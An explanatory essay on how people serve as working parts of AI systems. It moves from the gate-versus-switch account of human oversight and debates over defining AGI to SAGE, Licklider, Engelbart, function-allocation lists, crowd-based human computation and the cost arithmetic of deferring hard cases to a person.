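# People as Working Parts of General AI Systems

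## What it means for a person to be part of an AI system

Some AI systems leave part of their work to a person. The machine carries a task up to a certain point, passes something to the person, and continues once it receives an answer. Engineers and lawyers usually call this a "human in the loop", but they use the phrase loosely, for people who do very different things. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) points out that it covers both an annotator who supplies labels each time a learning program requests them and a manager who could, in theory, overrule a hiring recommendation.

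A general research assistant makes a convenient example. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe one that can browse the web, run code and write documents on a shared computer. Its user asks for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The work splits into functions, a function being one job inside a system:

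- **Goals:** settling what the report should answer, and for whom.
- **Information gathering:** finding and reading articles and datasets.
- **Planning:** choosing the steps and their order.
- **Judging results:** deciding whether a source is reliable or an analysis holds up.
- **Authorising actions:** permitting steps with consequences, such as logging in to a paid database.
- **Acting:** running the code and writing the report.

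Suppose a person takes over judging sources while software still performs the other five functions. The assistant finds a hundred articles and sends the person a list of them, with the claim it would draw from each. The person marks each article usable or unusable, and the assistant writes the report from the usable ones. The assistant cannot start writing until it has these marks, so the person is a human component, meaning a person whose contribution the system needs to produce its output.

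Some writers count far more people as parts of the system. Prakash and Mathewson (2020), in *Conceptualization and Framework of Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, call a system hybrid if it uses both human and machine intelligence at any point in its life cycle. They knew of no AI system that didn't qualify, because people collect the data and debug the models. But a human component contributes while the system is running, and someone who labelled training images years ago has no effect on whether today's report appears.

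### Whether the whole counts as an AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most kinds of intellectual work a person can. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems on ten cognitive abilities. The definition matters because people already say that machines have met it. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that his personal view was much the same. Neither man named a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and no generally accepted test exists. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026) reports that by some older definitions AGI came several years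 ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

Now suppose the research assistant can do everything a good analyst does except judge whether a source is sound, and a person does that for it. Together they can handle any question an analyst could. Is the combination an AGI?

The way researchers test AI gives one reason to count a person as part of an AI system. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend evaluating a system as a whole, with its built-in tools and modules, partly because outsiders often cannot separate the parts and partly because people do not use the bare model. They add that the human brain has modules too. If a search engine can be a part, a person might be one as well. Krinkin and Shichkina (2022), in *Cognitive Architecture for Co-Evolutionary Hybrid Intelligence*, doubt that machine learning from data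 will produce general intelligence on its own, and they design a system with a person as one component. They argue that a suitable interface makes people and machines interchangeable for functions both can perform, such as searching or classifying.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes a "patchwork AGI", in which general ability arises from a network of AI agents with complementary skills, though no single agent has them all. This offers some further support, but only partial, because the network in that account grows denser as agents replace human labour.

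The case against counting a person as part of an AI system starts with the word "artificial". The Mechanical Turk was presented as a chess-playing machine, but a person inside it played the games, so Prakash and Mathewson classify it as human computation. If that person's abilities counted as the machine's, any box with a competent adult inside would count as generally intelligent.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a less extreme version of the worry, using the term "capability contortions" for workarounds in which a system's strengths cover for its weaknesses and create a brittle illusion of generality. A search tool, for instance, can hide a model's unreliable recall. Burnell and colleagues concede that their own approach has a similar problem, since a memory test taken with internet access measures the ability to search. At minimum, they propose giving the human comparison group the same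 tools. This remedy is demanding when the component is a person, because the analyst being compared with the system should then have a colleague to judge sources too.

The case against calling a system an AGI seems stronger when a person fills a real gap in its abilities. But a person's involvement does not by itself settle whether the system is an AGI. *Physical AI* (2026) separates autonomy from intelligence, noting that designers may choose to keep a system with sophisticated reasoning under close supervision. Feng and colleagues likewise treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. So an assistant that judges sources as well as any analyst could still be an AGI even if its developers require a human signature. An assistant that cannot judge sources is not an AGI, even if it produces good reports with a person's help.

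Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure the difference, which they call assisted evaluation. The tester first runs the system on a set of tasks with no human help. If it misses a chosen success threshold, the tester allows approvals and rejections, then consultation, and so on until it passes. The result is the least human involvement with which the system succeeds. An assistant programmed to wait for a signature would fail the unaided round whatever its ability, so to measure ability, the tester would have to lift that rule first. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the well-educated-adult definition of AGI does not state whether performance in response to a prompt is enough, which leaves unclear whether a machine that depends on a person for its goals could qualify.

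### Gates and switches

Whether or not the whole system should be called AGI, one can ask what position the person holds in it. Baum and Laux answer this in steps, by looking at what causes what while the system is running.

1. Choose a decision process and its output. The output may be a score, a recommendation or an action.
2. Identify the default course of events, meaning what happens when nobody outside the process intervenes.
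3. A person is *in the loop* if no run of the process can produce an effective output without that person's contribution. Baum and Laux call this role constitutive and compare the person to a gate.
4. A person is *on the loop* if every default run produces an output without them, but they can step in and prevent, change or override it, or alter the process itself. This role is corrective, and the person resembles a switch.

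The contrast is sharpest between a required approval and a veto window. Suppose the research assistant has drafted a survey to send to two hundred economists. Under an approval rule, the emails wait until the person clicks "send". Under a veto rule, they go out in ten minutes unless the person clicks "stop". The two screens may look almost identical, but if the person is asleep, all two hundred economists get the email under the veto rule and none do under the approval rule. An influential scale of levels of automation lists these arrangements as neighbouring steps, five and six, which Baum and Laux think hides a difference in kind.

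A person who watches and deliberately does nothing is a gate if the output cannot take effect without their endorsement, however routine that endorsement has become. If the output can take effect without it, their silence makes no causal difference to that output, although they would have stopped a bad one. When a person on the loop does step in, they become necessary for that one result but not for the process, which would have produced some output anyway.

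People can also make corrections at different times. They may stop an output before it takes effect, review past outputs every week and adjust the system, or set limits in advance and revise them later. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study that uses this taxonomy, covers periodic review.

Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for a person on the loop who has been systematically prepared for the job and can consciously monitor the system and intervene to reduce the risks substantially. Someone who clicks "approve" all day without looking is therefore a human component but not an overseer. One person can hold both roles, but then running the process conflicts with checking it.

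Being necessary to a system is also different from being in charge of it. In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) sort systems by who makes the decision, and call a system "human-in-the-loop" when the AI does. One of their examples is a video recommender that takes corrections from people but chooses what to show. They contrast this with a physician who prescribes steroids for a knee injury, receives a software warning that the patient has diabetes, and then decides what to do. Baum and Laux's definitions apply the phrase to nearly opposite cases. Under them, the physician is in the loop because no prescription appears without her, but the people who correct the recommender are not, provided that it goes on recommending videos without them.

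### A system that asks only about hard cases

Many designs consult a person only some of the time. *Physical AI* describes a robot that works on its own and asks for human help when its uncertainty passes an acceptable threshold. Natarajan and colleagues mention grading software that comments on common mistakes while an instructor reviews the uncertain cases. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article about halting AI agents, ranks systems by autonomy. It places systems that hand back control when something unexpected happens in the middle, between tools that only propose actions and systems that run continuously but can be overridden by a person.

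The gate-and-switch account has no category between "in the loop" and "on the loop". Suppose the research assistant judges most sources by itself and refers only the doubtful ones, say six in a hundred, to a person. The person is not in the loop, because ninety-four verdicts appear without them. They are not on the loop either, because the definition requires every default run to end in an output, and six runs stop and wait.

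The trouble lies in treating the judging of sources as one process. Baum and Laux say themselves that the classification depends on where one draws the boundaries of a process, and they illustrate this with a self-driving car. The driver must confirm each lane change (in the loop) and can override the choice of route (on the loop). Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to intervene, so the driver can at most adjust its settings beforehand. The assistant's work divides in a similar way by type of case. Write *u* for the assistant's uncertainty about a source and *t* for the threshold above which it asks:

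- **Clear cases (*u* at or below *t*).** A verdict appears by default. The person is on the loop if they can see the verdict and reverse it; otherwise they have no role in it.
- **Doubtful cases (*u* above *t*).** No verdict appears until the person gives one. The person is in the loop.
- **The sorting.** The assistant estimates *u* and compares it with *t* for every source, with no help. The person can at most correct this step, for instance by lowering *t* after finding mistakes among the clear cases.

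With this division, the definitions apply again and the system's weaknesses are easier to see. If the assistant confidently misjudges a source, *u* is low and the source never reaches the person. The gate on doubtful cases doesn't protect against that error, which only someone who inspects the clear cases or the sorting could catch.

The classification also depends on what happens when the person doesn't answer. In one version of Feng and colleagues' example, the assistant turns to its user only when it meets an obstacle. It asks for a key, a kind of password, to a data-analysis tool, and if the user has none, it changes the analysis to avoid the tool. Later it asks the user to confirm the report's format and writes nothing until the user agrees to one. The user is therefore a gate for the format, but the assistant can proceed without the key. By the letter of the definition, a user who supplies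 the key is on the loop, because the key changes an output that would have appeared anyway. The word "corrective" fits this case poorly, since nothing had gone wrong.

### Judging independently and judging through the machine

Baum and Laux draw a second distinction because two people in the same position may reach their answers in very different ways. Their examples are a judge and a surgeon, both of whom are gates. In *complementary* arrangements, the person forms a judgment separately from the machine. The judge, deciding a parole case, receives a computed risk score and weighs it alongside the law, the facts of the case and personal impressions. In *hybrid* arrangements, the person thinks using the machine's representations. The surgeon's augmented-reality display merges earlier scans, live sensor readings and AI labels for types of tissue into the field of view, showing boundaries that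 would otherwise be invisible.

Baum and Laux distinguish the arrangements by asking whether the person could in principle have formed the same judgment by independent means. The judge could have and the surgeon could not, though Baum and Laux allow for many degrees in between.

The test depends heavily on the words "in principle". If the person who judges sources for the research assistant reads only the assistant's summaries, the arrangement still passes as complementary, because they could have read the articles. Yet if a summary leaves out that a survey had thirty respondents, the person's verdict will suffer. An independent check depends more on what the person actually looked at than on what they could have looked at. Even the parole example is less clear-cut than it seems. Baum and Laux cite work by Green and Chen showing that algorithmic risk scores can systematically alter people's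 decisions, and sometimes make them worse or less fair.

### Five roles

Feng and colleagues rank a user's possible roles from most to least active: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Sorting roles by the person's function shows more directly what person and machine exchange. A *called-on helper* performs steps that the machine cannot. A machine that receives such help can still be quite autonomous. A scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a level at which the AI drives the interaction and the human gives guidance or performs subtasks. A *stand-in* does the work of a part that developers are still building or training. Prakash and Mathewson describe Calendar.help, a meeting-scheduling service that began with human experts, moved some tasks to online crowd workers and later automated a few. The other roles are the *source of goals*, the *judge* and the *approver*,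 and one person may hold several at once.

In any of these roles, a person gets tired, unlike a software part. Krinkin and Shichkina note that someone who clearly outperforms the machine at the start of a long session may do worse than it by the end, so their design monitors the person's condition and allows tasks to be moved to other agents.

The table lists each role in the research assistant. The last column separates gates from roles the assistant can work without, and its entries depend on the design.

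| Role | What the person receives | What the person returns | If no answer comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called-on helper | A step the assistant cannot complete, such as an unreadable scan of a table | The missing result, here the figures in the table | The report waits, or the assistant leaves the table out |
| Stand-in | The inputs meant for an unfinished part, such as articles to sort by topic | The output that part should give, which developers may keep as training data | The function is missing until the part works |
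| Source of goals | A request for direction, or a proposed reading of the task | The question to answer, with priorities and limits | The assistant does not start, or works from its own guess |
| Judge | Sources, drafts or rival analyses | A verdict, score, ranking or correction | The results wait, or go into the report unchecked |
| Approver | A proposed action, such as sending the survey | Permission or refusal | The action does not happen |

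## Early designs for joining people and computers

Several of these roles are older than any AI research assistant. In the 1950s the United States Air Force built the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), a network of radars and computers for defending North America against bombers. Its staff made judgments, gave approvals and did the work of missing equipment. During the same years, psychologists and engineers began asking which jobs people should do in such systems.

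### Operators in the SAGE air-defence system

Before SAGE, air defence depended on people at every step, and aircraft had become too fast for them, according to IBM's 1959 manual for the SAGE computers, *Introduction to AN/FSQ-7 Combat Direction Central*. *Sage*, a 1957 computing conference paper by Everett, Zraket and Bennington, describes direction centres each staffed by more than a hundred officers and airmen, most of them at consoles connected to a computer with almost 60,000 vacuum tubes. MITRE, where Everett was technical director, counts 24 such centres at full deployment.

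*SAGE Talk Transcript*, the text of a presentation on the system, describes how a centre handles a suspicious aircraft. The sequence below combines that account with IBM's.

1. Radars detect an aircraft. The computer works out its position and draws its track on the consoles.
2. The computer compares the track with filed flight plans. Some aircraft also carry equipment that identifies them automatically.
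3. Tracking operators pass unidentified tracks to the identification section, whose operators decide whether they are hostile.
4. Senior officers size up the threat and assign the track to a weapons director, who decides whether to send interceptors.
5. The computer guides the interceptors towards the target and later helps them back to base.

The weapons director is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because no interceptor takes off without the director's decision. Identification is more like the research assistant that refers only doubtful sources to a person, since an aircraft with the right equipment can be identified without human judgment.

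Everett and colleagues name three kinds of work that remained with the operators. Operators relayed the computer's outputs by telephone or radio, recognised certain patterns faster than computers of the time could, and made tactical judgments, such as identifying aircraft and committing weapons. The engineers thought people were better at the patterns and the judgments. The centres used voice lines wherever automatic transmission was unnecessary, too expensive or not feasible, so operators relaying messages sometimes took the place of a missing data link.

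The computer sent the operators far more information than they sent back. It could generate over 100,000 bits a second for the displays, while all the keyboards in a centre together could supply about 4,000 bits every few seconds. An operator at a single console could enter 25 to 100 bits at a time by pressing buttons. The computer checked these entries and could show the operator, on a small second screen, why it had rejected an action.

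According to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*, missiles had replaced aircraft as the main threat by the time SAGE became fully operational in 1963. SAGE offers a detailed example of dividing work between people and a computer, but that division was never tested in the war for which the Air Force built the system.

### Licklider's three arrangements

Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, contrasted three ways of combining a person with a machine. Licklider, a psychologist, separated them mainly by who helps whom:

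- **Mechanically extended man.** The person supplies the initiative, the direction and the standard of success. The machine extends the person's arm or eye. Licklider took this phrase from an earlier writer, J. D. North.
- **Humanly extended machine.** Designers set out to automate everything and fall short. The people who remain mainly perform functions that proved infeasible to automate, and they are there "more to help than to be helped".
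- **Man-computer symbiosis.** A person and a computer with very different abilities work closely together, and each supplies what the other lacks. Licklider's model was the fig tree, which depends on a particular insect for pollination, while the insect's larva depends on the fig for food.

Licklider wrote that no man-computer symbiosis existed yet. He called humanly extended machines "semi-automatic", a term that is also part of SAGE's name, and he had large computer-centred control systems in mind. But the description fits SAGE only partly. It fits the operator who relays messages by telephone well, but the weapons director less so, because Everett and colleagues thought people were better at tactical judgment, regardless of what engineers could automate. Licklider mentions SAGE only in another part of the paper, where he uses its potential to suggest courses of action to show that a person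 and a computer might plausibly arrive at the same recommendation together.

He also had doubts about having operators at separate consoles coordinate through a computer. He reported that laboratory experiments had repeatedly found important advantages in letting a team coordinate informally around one large display, but he gave no figures.

Symbiosis was meant to help with problems that a person could not fully specify beforehand. A computer in 1960 followed a program whose author had to foresee every alternative, and an unforeseen one halted the process. Licklider wanted the computer to take part earlier, while the person was still working out the question, and to answer quickly enough to influence the person's next thought. He illustrated the delays of existing practice with an imagined battle that would be over by the time the computer produced its results. The commander would formulate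 the problem one day and spend the next with a programmer. The following week, the computer would calculate for 47 seconds and print a twenty-foot sheet of numbers that only suggested a tactic to simulate.

Licklider suspected that language might be the most serious obstacle. People usually instruct each other by naming a goal, but the computers of his day had to be given every step in order.

### Where the thinking time went

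Licklider based his argument for the partnership partly on a study of himself. He could find no time-and-motion analysis of scientific work, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think or decide. He once needed to compare six experiments on how background noise affects the intelligibility of speech. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting their results. Once they were comparable, he saw the answer in a few seconds.

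The figure impressed him because it implied a large possible speed-up. If preparation takes 85 per cent of the time and a machine does all of it instantly, each problem takes 15 per cent of the original time, so the person could get through nearly seven times as many (1 / 0.15). If the machine only halves the preparation time, each problem takes 0.425 + 0.15 = 0.575 of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.7 times.

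These numbers deserve little weight as measurements. Licklider observed only himself, and he knew that the sample was inadequate. Keeping records became his main activity, so he gave up the detailed records he had planned. He hoped that his pattern was not typical but feared that it was. The calculation also assumes that the preparation can run without him. But someone still has to decide what to plot next because, as he pointed out, such tasks come in unforeseen and constantly changing sequences.

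Perhaps more important than the percentage, he found that his choice of what to attempt depended to an embarrassing extent on whether the clerical work was feasible. A faster way of plotting graphs would therefore have changed which problems he took on, as well as how long each one took.

### The person's share in symbiosis

In Licklider's division of functions, people set the goals and supply the motivation, "at least in the early years". They form hypotheses, ask questions, define the criteria and evaluate what the equipment produces. The computer turns hypotheses into models, tests them against data, runs simulations, plots graphs and does the other routine work between decisions. It may also make simple statistical evaluations of proposed actions and recognise some patterns, though its role in these tasks is secondary. Of the roles in the table above, the person is mostly a source of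 goals and a judge.

The person also handles very improbable situations. Each may be too rare to justify its own program, but Licklider noted that their combined probability is often too large to neglect. Suppose a system faces 1,000 unrelated kinds of emergency, each with one chance in 10,000 of happening on a given day. The chance of at least one that day is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000, or about 9.5 per cent, so a system that had no way to handle them would face an emergency it couldn't deal with roughly every ten days.

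People also fill gaps in a solution or a program when the computer has no routine that applies. This complicates the three-way contrast, because the operators of a humanly extended machine also fill gaps, so that function alone does not show which arrangement a person is in. Symbiosis differs because the person who fills the gaps also chooses the problem and guides the general line of thought.

Licklider didn't expect the arrangement to last forever. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain in most of the functions then considered exclusively human, and he preferred to concede the distant future to them rather than argue about it. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. That left about five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen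 might be 10 or 500. The range is too wide to be a useful forecast, but it shows that he was dividing functions between people and machines for an interim period. He did not guarantee that people would always set the goals or do the evaluation.

### Engelbart's larger unit

Licklider wrote about two partners, a person and a computer, while Douglas Engelbart, a researcher at the Stanford Research Institute, wanted to improve a larger unit that included the person's habits and training. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he called it the H-LAM/T system, for a *human* using *language*, *artefacts* and *methodology* in which he is *trained*. Artefacts are physical objects for handling materials or symbols, including computers. Language includes the concepts into which a person divides the world and the symbols for them. Methodology is the procedures and strategies people use to organise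 their work, and training makes them skilled enough to use all three effectively. Engelbart's purpose was augmentation, which meant using machines to extend what a person can do rather than to replace the person.

Engelbart illustrated the idea with an imaginary architect who works at a screen three feet across, controlled by a computer that Engelbart calls a "clerk". The architect points to two spots on a hillside, and the computer displays the distance and the difference in height. He specifies a six-inch floor slab and twelve-inch walls, and the building begins to appear on the screen. Later he wonders whether sunlight reflected from the windows could blind a driver on the road above. The computer calculates that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

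Engelbart had three terms for the processes in work like this. An *explicit-human* process happens entirely within the person, such as realising that a reflection might endanger a driver. An *explicit-artefact* process happens entirely within the equipment, such as calculating the angle of the sun. A *composite* process combines the two, as the glare check does as a whole. In Engelbart's example, the architect, not the computer, makes every change to the design, including any change to the window's position.

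The boundary can shift with the difficulty of the task. Engelbart divides writing a memo into planning it, developing its subject matter, composing the text, producing a copy and distributing it. For a one-paragraph memo, a person may do the first three steps in their head. A complex memo needs at least pencil and paper from the start, so every step becomes composite.

Someone must also select, order and supervise the steps, which Engelbart calls the executive capability. Engelbart (1963), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, a shorter version of the report, adds that a person has limited talent to divide between executive work and the task itself. A computer that only made the executive work easier would free effort for everything else. He describes the human in the system as its policy maker, goal setter, supervisor, scheduler, specialist, clerk and janitor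 at different times, and often several of these at once.

Engelbart expected the largest gains to come when a new tool led to further changes in how people worked. He imagined a typewriter with a hand-held reader that could copy passages from old drafts. Besides saving typing, it would let writers rearrange drafts freely, write down thoughts in any order and sort them later, and keep more elaborate files because updating them was easier. Timing people on their old tasks with the new machine would not measure most of these gains.

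Engelbart's account also bears on whether a person and a machine together could count as an AGI. He accepted the phrase "intelligence amplification" for his goal as long as it did not imply that anyone's native intelligence increased, and he attributed the amplified intelligence to the whole H-LAM/T system. By the same reasoning, the research assistant and the person who judges its sources might be generally intelligent as a pair, though the software alone is not.

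Neither Licklider nor Engelbart had experiments to show that such partnerships would work, and the architect and his clerk were openly fictional. In 1963, Engelbart himself placed his report and Licklider's paper among works that offered speculations and possibilities without significant experimental results.

### Lists, levels and stages

Engineers building a control room needed a rule for deciding which functions to automate. The psychologist Paul Fitts edited a 1951 report on the future of air navigation and traffic control that included an early attempt at one. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reproduces the report's eleven comparisons between people and "present-day machines", which are paraphrased below.

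| People appeared better at | Machines appeared better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
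| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

A designer who applies the list literally automates whatever is in the right-hand column and gives the rest to a person. But the columns go out of date. Storing large amounts of information for a long time, for example, no longer seems to be a human speciality. By 2011, de Winter and Dodou could cite machines that surpassed people under some circumstances at chess, face recognition and lip-reading, and machine learning as a form of inductive reasoning. The report's contributors had warned that nobody could know what future machines would do.

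De Winter and Dodou nevertheless defend the principle behind the list, which is to automate a function if a machine does it better than a person and otherwise leave it to the person. They think this captures the most important regularity in how automation spreads, and they value its simplicity. But the principle guarantees people no permanent role, because the list of functions they do better shrinks each time a machine overtakes them at one, and could eventually be empty.

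The psychologist Nehemiah Jordan made the related complaint in 1963 that once a person becomes comparable to a machine, a machine can replace that person. A year earlier, Fitts had reasoned that if psychologists understood how a person performs a function, engineers could in principle build a device to perform it as well or better. A function might therefore appear in the human column only because psychologists had yet to explain it. Fitts came to call his attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

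De Winter and Dodou reply that the list did recognise abilities nobody could describe mechanically, and give inductive reasoning as their example. The example is a poor one, because the same article credits computers with inductive reasoning through machine learning. Their observation that people in the highly automated systems of 2011 still kept track of the bigger picture and improvised is more convincing. However, it is evidence about the machines of 2011, so it becomes outdated in the same way as the list.

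Sidney Dekker and David Woods objected to dividing tasks by fixed strengths. They argued in 2002 that when a machine takes over a function, it changes what the remaining people do and creates new strengths and weaknesses in them. They advised designers to ask how people and automation can coordinate instead of who does what. De Winter and Dodou answer that theories of this kind give no guidance on whether to automate a particular function. Both points seem right, since a designer still has to allocate the work but cannot assume that people's abilities will stay the same afterwards. The 1951 report had already warned that pilots might lose manual skill by relying on an autopilot and that people might fail to take over from a broken machine. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) later made these problems well known.

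Fitts's list also treats each function as wholly human or wholly mechanical. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely operated underwater machines, for which this choice was too crude. An operator might show a mechanical arm how to unscrew a nut, let the computer repeat the movement, and take back control if the nut stuck. Sheridan and Verplank proposed a scale of ten levels. In the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, made standard, it runs roughly like this:

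1. The computer offers no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then acts.
7. It acts and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts and informs the person only if asked.
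9. It acts and informs the person only if the computer itself so decides.
10. It decides and acts on its own and ignores the person.

The levels vary different things, although they are numbered as if they measured one steadily increasing quantity. Levels two to four differ in how far the computer narrows the person's choice. At level five the computer needs the person's approval to act, while at level six it acts unless the person stops it. At levels seven to nine the computer acts in the same way, and only its reporting to the person differs. A system at level eight may therefore be less informative than one at level seven without being more capable.

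A single level also cannot describe a system that automates some parts of a job more than others. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divide the job into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. The breakdown below applies these stages to SAGE and Engelbart's architect.

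| Stage | SAGE | The architect's workstation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Mostly automatic radar reports, with some by teletype or voice | Survey data already in the computer; catalogue details on request |
| Analysing it | The computer follows tracks; operators identify doubtful aircraft | The computer calculates views, distances and glare; the architect studies them |
| Selecting an action | Officers commit weapons | The architect chooses the form and materials |
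| Carrying it out | The computer guides interceptors, by data link or voice | The computer redraws and stores the design |

Parasuraman and colleagues propose that designers choose a level of automation at each stage by first considering its likely effects on the person, including mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. Designers then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. This partly answers Dekker and Woods's objection, because it treats automation as something that changes human work. But the stages describe a person as an information processor, and people in real control rooms may not behave that way. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study such operators, agree with fellow researcher Kaber that this can leave a frustrating gap between what the models predict and what observers see.

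### Helping a person or filling a gap

SAGE and the architect's workstation have nearly the same profile across the four stages. In both, machines gather and process much of the information, people make the main decisions, and machines help to carry them out. But the architect can change the site, ask an unplanned question or give up on the building, and the computer's work changes in response. A SAGE tracking operator deals with whatever appears on the screen and replies by pressing the buttons provided. Licklider's contrast between helping and being helped describes this difference, which the levels and stages leave out.

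The difference between these designs matters most when the machine improves. Once engineers install a data link, an air-defence centre works faster and has no reason to keep the operators who relayed messages by telephone. But when an architect's computer gets better at calculating glare, the architect can try more windows. Engelbart's system was meant to improve the person's understanding as well as produce solutions, so removing the person would defeat one of its two purposes.

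Later designs can place a person in either position, sometimes with the same task. The research assistant described earlier, for example, needs someone to mark a hundred articles as usable or unusable. An economist might do it to understand the subject, and change the question when an article surprises her. Or the assistant might do as human-computation services do and send the articles one at a time to a contractor who never sees the question or the finished report. A program that judged sources well would give the economist a better tool but replace the contractor.

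## The person called on for steps the machine cannot do

The contractor who marks articles for the research assistant works like a function in a computer program. Another part of the program sends the function input, waits, and uses the result. When the function is a person, the software can get past steps that would otherwise stop it, but the rest of the program then has to handle answers that cost money, arrive late and are sometimes wrong.

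Suppose the assistant needs wage figures from a scanned table that its software cannot read. The call might go like this:

1. The program notices that it has failed, or that its confidence in its own reading is below some threshold.
2. It cuts out the table and writes a question that a stranger to the project can answer, such as "Type the figures in the third column."
3. It sends both to someone who is free and qualified, with a time limit.
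4. It checks the reply, for instance by testing whether the figures add up to the total printed at the bottom.
5. If the reply passes, the program puts the figures into its analysis. If the reply fails or time runs out, it asks someone else or leaves the table out.

As with the sources, the program never sends a mistake to a person if it is confident in its answer. The person's reply is also hard to check, because a program that could not read the table usually has little to compare the reply with, unless a printed total happens to be legible.

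### Human computation

The computer scientist Luis von Ahn popularised the term "human computation" with his 2005 doctoral thesis of that title. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (Kashima, Oyama and colleagues, 2022) describes it as enlisting people, often large numbers of strangers, to solve problems that are difficult for AI alone. The paper's early examples include VizWiz, which answers questions about images for people with impaired vision, and reCAPTCHA, which von Ahn helped to build.

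Websites used reCAPTCHA to keep out automated programs by asking visitors to type two distorted words. The system had the correct answer for only one. The other was a scanned word that text-recognition software had failed to read. A visitor who typed the known word correctly had probably read the unknown one correctly too, and the system accepted a reading once enough people agreed on it. Von Ahn and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2008 that the method transcribed more than 99 per cent of words correctly. Many of the visitors did not know they were transcribing books.

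Comparing several people's answers is still the main way to check them. If three workers are each right 90 per cent of the time and make mistakes independently, at least two of them will be right 97.2 per cent of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). This cuts the error rate from 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent but triples the price. The calculation fails if a blurred digit misleads everyone in the same way. In *Directions in Hybrid Intelligence*, a review of research at Microsoft, Kamar notes that methods for correcting individual workers' mistakes can fail when something about the task biases a whole group.

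Employers can also mix in questions whose answers they already know. Kashima and colleagues point out that a worker who gets nearly all of these wrong can still be useful. Someone who ticks junk mail when the instructions were to tick normal mail is consistently answering the opposite question. The program can reverse those answers, but it can't recover anything from a worker who clicks at random.

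### Splitting a job between strangers

Voting works for a single word, but not directly for a job like shortening an essay, because no two people will return the same text. Michael Bernstein and colleagues faced this problem in *Soylent* (2010), which describes a Microsoft Word add-in that sent users' paragraphs to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, to be shortened or proofread.

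Bernstein and colleagues found that roughly 30 per cent of the results they got from open-ended tasks were poor. Some workers did as little as they could, perhaps correcting one obvious spelling mistake in a paragraph full of errors. Others did too much and made changes that nobody had requested. The researchers' answer was a pattern called find-fix-verify, which gives each stage to different people:

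1. **Find.** A group of workers marks passages that need attention. The software keeps those that at least a fifth of the group marked.
2. **Fix.** For each passage, a few other workers write a replacement.
3. **Verify.** A few more workers vote on the replacements and reject bad ones. Nobody who wrote a replacement may vote.

A worker at the fix stage cannot fix only the easiest mistake in the paragraph, because other people have already chosen the passage. An over-eager worker can do only limited damage, since the task covers just that passage. Workers who write fixes are not allowed to vote, so they cannot approve their own work.

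If ten people look for passages to change, and four people fix and four vote on each of four passages, the pattern takes 42 contributions for one paragraph (10 + 4 × 8). In Bernstein and colleagues' tests of proofreading, the crowd caught about two-thirds of the errors, while Word's checker caught under a third. Language models can now shorten and proofread text without human help, so Soylent's workers would no longer be doing something software cannot. Getting careful free-form work from strangers remains difficult for any system that still needs it.

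### When asking is worth the cost

Deferral means that the machine hands a case to a person instead of deciding it itself. It pays when the expected drop in error is worth more than the cost of asking. For a particular case, write *m* for the probability that the machine errs, *p* for the probability that the person errs, *L* for the cost of an error and *c* for the cost of the question. The rule is to ask when

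(*m* − *p*) × *L* > *c*.

For example, a machine might face 900 easy cases and 100 hard ones. If it errs on 4 per cent of the easy cases and 40 per cent of the hard ones, it makes 36 + 40 = 76 errors. A person who errs on 10 per cent of both kinds would make 100 errors working alone.

If the machine defers every hard case to the person, it still makes 36 errors on the easy ones, but the person makes only 10 on the hard ones, so the total falls to 46. The person improves the result despite being less accurate than the machine overall, because the person is more accurate on the hard cases.

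In practice, cases do not arrive labelled "easy" or "hard", so the component that assigns them, often called a router, has to estimate which are which. If it sends only half of the 100 hard cases to the person, the person makes 5 errors on those 50 and the machine makes 20 on the other 50. With the machine's 36 errors on the easy cases, the total is 61. If the router also sends 5 per cent of the easy cases to the person by mistake, the total rises to about 64, because the person makes more errors than the machine on easy cases.

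| Arrangement | Errors per 1,000 cases | Questions to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 76 | 0 |
| Person alone | 100 | 1,000 |
| Defer every hard case | 46 | 100 |
| Defer half of the hard cases | 61 | 50 |
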